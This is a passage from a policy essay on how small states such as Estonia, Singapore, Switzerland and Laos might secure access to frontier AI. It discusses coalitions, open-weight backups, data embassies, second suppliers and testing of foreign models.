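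The proposal assumes that the United States and China would accept limits and could check each other's compliance. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) reports that the Chinese government has pushed back against calls for a slowdown, but that Chinese technology and policy experts, much like their American counterparts, are sceptical rather than flatly opposed. Persuasion might therefore have some effect in both countries.

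Middle powers may also form a coalition too late for it to matter. Leicht and Singer (2026) warn in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI's progress, and Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers underestimate how fast it is moving. Still, a small country gives up little by joining a coalition and could gain a lot.

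### Choices for one to ten million people

Estonia has about 1.4 million people, Singapore six million and Switzerland nine million. None of them could pay for a frontier model alone. By Leicht's estimate, a model would cost a country of five million people $100,000 per person. In a coalition of 750 million people, the same country would owe about $3.3 billion, but it would have less than 1% of the coalition's population and probably little say over who used the model.

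As in the scale-or-labour model of government cloud use, small rich countries have too few people to share the large fixed cost of training a frontier model. They can still train less advanced ones. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model, in September 2025. It would be a useful backup for translation or office work if the premium were small, but it is well below the frontier and would be a poor substitute for the best models in cyber defence.

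Specialisation is open to a few small countries that already have a strong industry. Switzerland has several companies in the AI supply chain, but they do most of that work abroad, which may limit the government's leverage. Estonia would have to create a niche almost from nothing. Winter-Levy and colleagues warn that countries can miss their chance by waiting for certainty. Taiwan began investing in chips in the early 1980s, long before anyone needed them for AI. Estonia, with 1.4 million people, can probably fund only one investment of this kind, and it has no other large industry to fall back on if that investment fails.

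Singapore hedges between American and Chinese AI models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has adapted open-weight models from companies in both countries to Southeast Asian languages. Atlas Institute (2025) describes Singapore as proof that "sovereignty is impossible, but strategic relevance is achievable". Its wealth, skilled officials and position in Asian trade help, and a poorer country of the same size would struggle to copy its approach. Singapore still depends heavily on American cloud companies.

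As an EU member, Estonia can buy through European contracts that it would be too small to negotiate itself, and European data-protection and competition rules influence AI companies more than Estonian ones would. Estonia also protects itself cheaply by keeping copies of essential government databases in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, about 1,600 km from Tallinn. Estonian law protects the data there, and the copies would survive an attack that destroyed the government's data centres at home.

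Switzerland and Singapore are outside the EU and would need other partners. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) recommends small groups of countries with complementary strengths. For example, one member might have cheap electricity and another the engineers. A group of four can agree faster than the EU's 27 members, but it has less money and buying power. Switzerland can also host talks on limits, which need a place acceptable to both superpowers. Geneva already hosts the UN's AI for Good summit.

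Laos, with nearly eight million people, has fewer choices. Leicht writes in the AI Frontiers article that low-income countries have especially little leverage. Laos has no chip industry to bargain with, and paying experts to combine American and Chinese systems could cost more than the systems are worth. It could still download a small open-weight model for schools or clinics and share the work of adapting it with its neighbours. The developer couldn't switch off a copy already running in Vientiane, though it could stop publishing new versions. Larger open-weight models need more computers, so downloading one would be of little use unless Laos could pay to run it.

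### Policies that hold up in most scenarios

An exclusive alliance with the United States could be valuable in Chokepoint World and Tiered Access. In Adopt for Advantage, it might mean giving up cheap Chinese models in return for very little. A jointly built frontier model is worthwhile mainly when the premium is large. Governments should hesitate to spend heavily on either before they know more, but delay is also risky. RAND has modelled how a lead in technology, its use and accumulated hardware can compound until followers can no longer catch up.

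Cheaper measures are easier to defend because they break even at a lower probability of harm. Suppose a government spends 0.2 to choose a second AI supplier under a different government's control and test it on the work it would take over. If this would prevent a loss of 3 in a cut-off, it is worthwhile when the chance of a cut-off is above about 7% (0.2 ÷ 3). The same reasoning favours contracts that let customers take their data elsewhere, copies of essential records on another continent, and written procedures for working without AI that hospital staff practise. The case for prompt security updates and stocks of fuel and medicines doesn't depend on any prediction about AI.

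Adopting AI quickly also makes sense in most scenarios if these protections accompany it. A hospital that uses foreign AI to schedule operations benefits every day, and a tested substitute limits the damage if the AI stops working. Avoiding AI would remove the risk of an interruption, but the hospital would lose the daily benefits, which could be large if AI keeps improving quickly.

A small government can also find out which scenario it is entering, but it needs a few specialists who can test foreign models. Chatham House recommends having such specialists for countries that align with a superpower. Suppose they give the same 50 hospital scheduling tasks to the best commercial model and to a free model running on the ministry's own computers. If the commercial model completes 45 and the free model 43, the commercial model has only a small advantage for that work, and the free one would be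 an adequate backup. If the scores six months later are 49 and 30, the ministry needs a better backup or a firmer guarantee of access.
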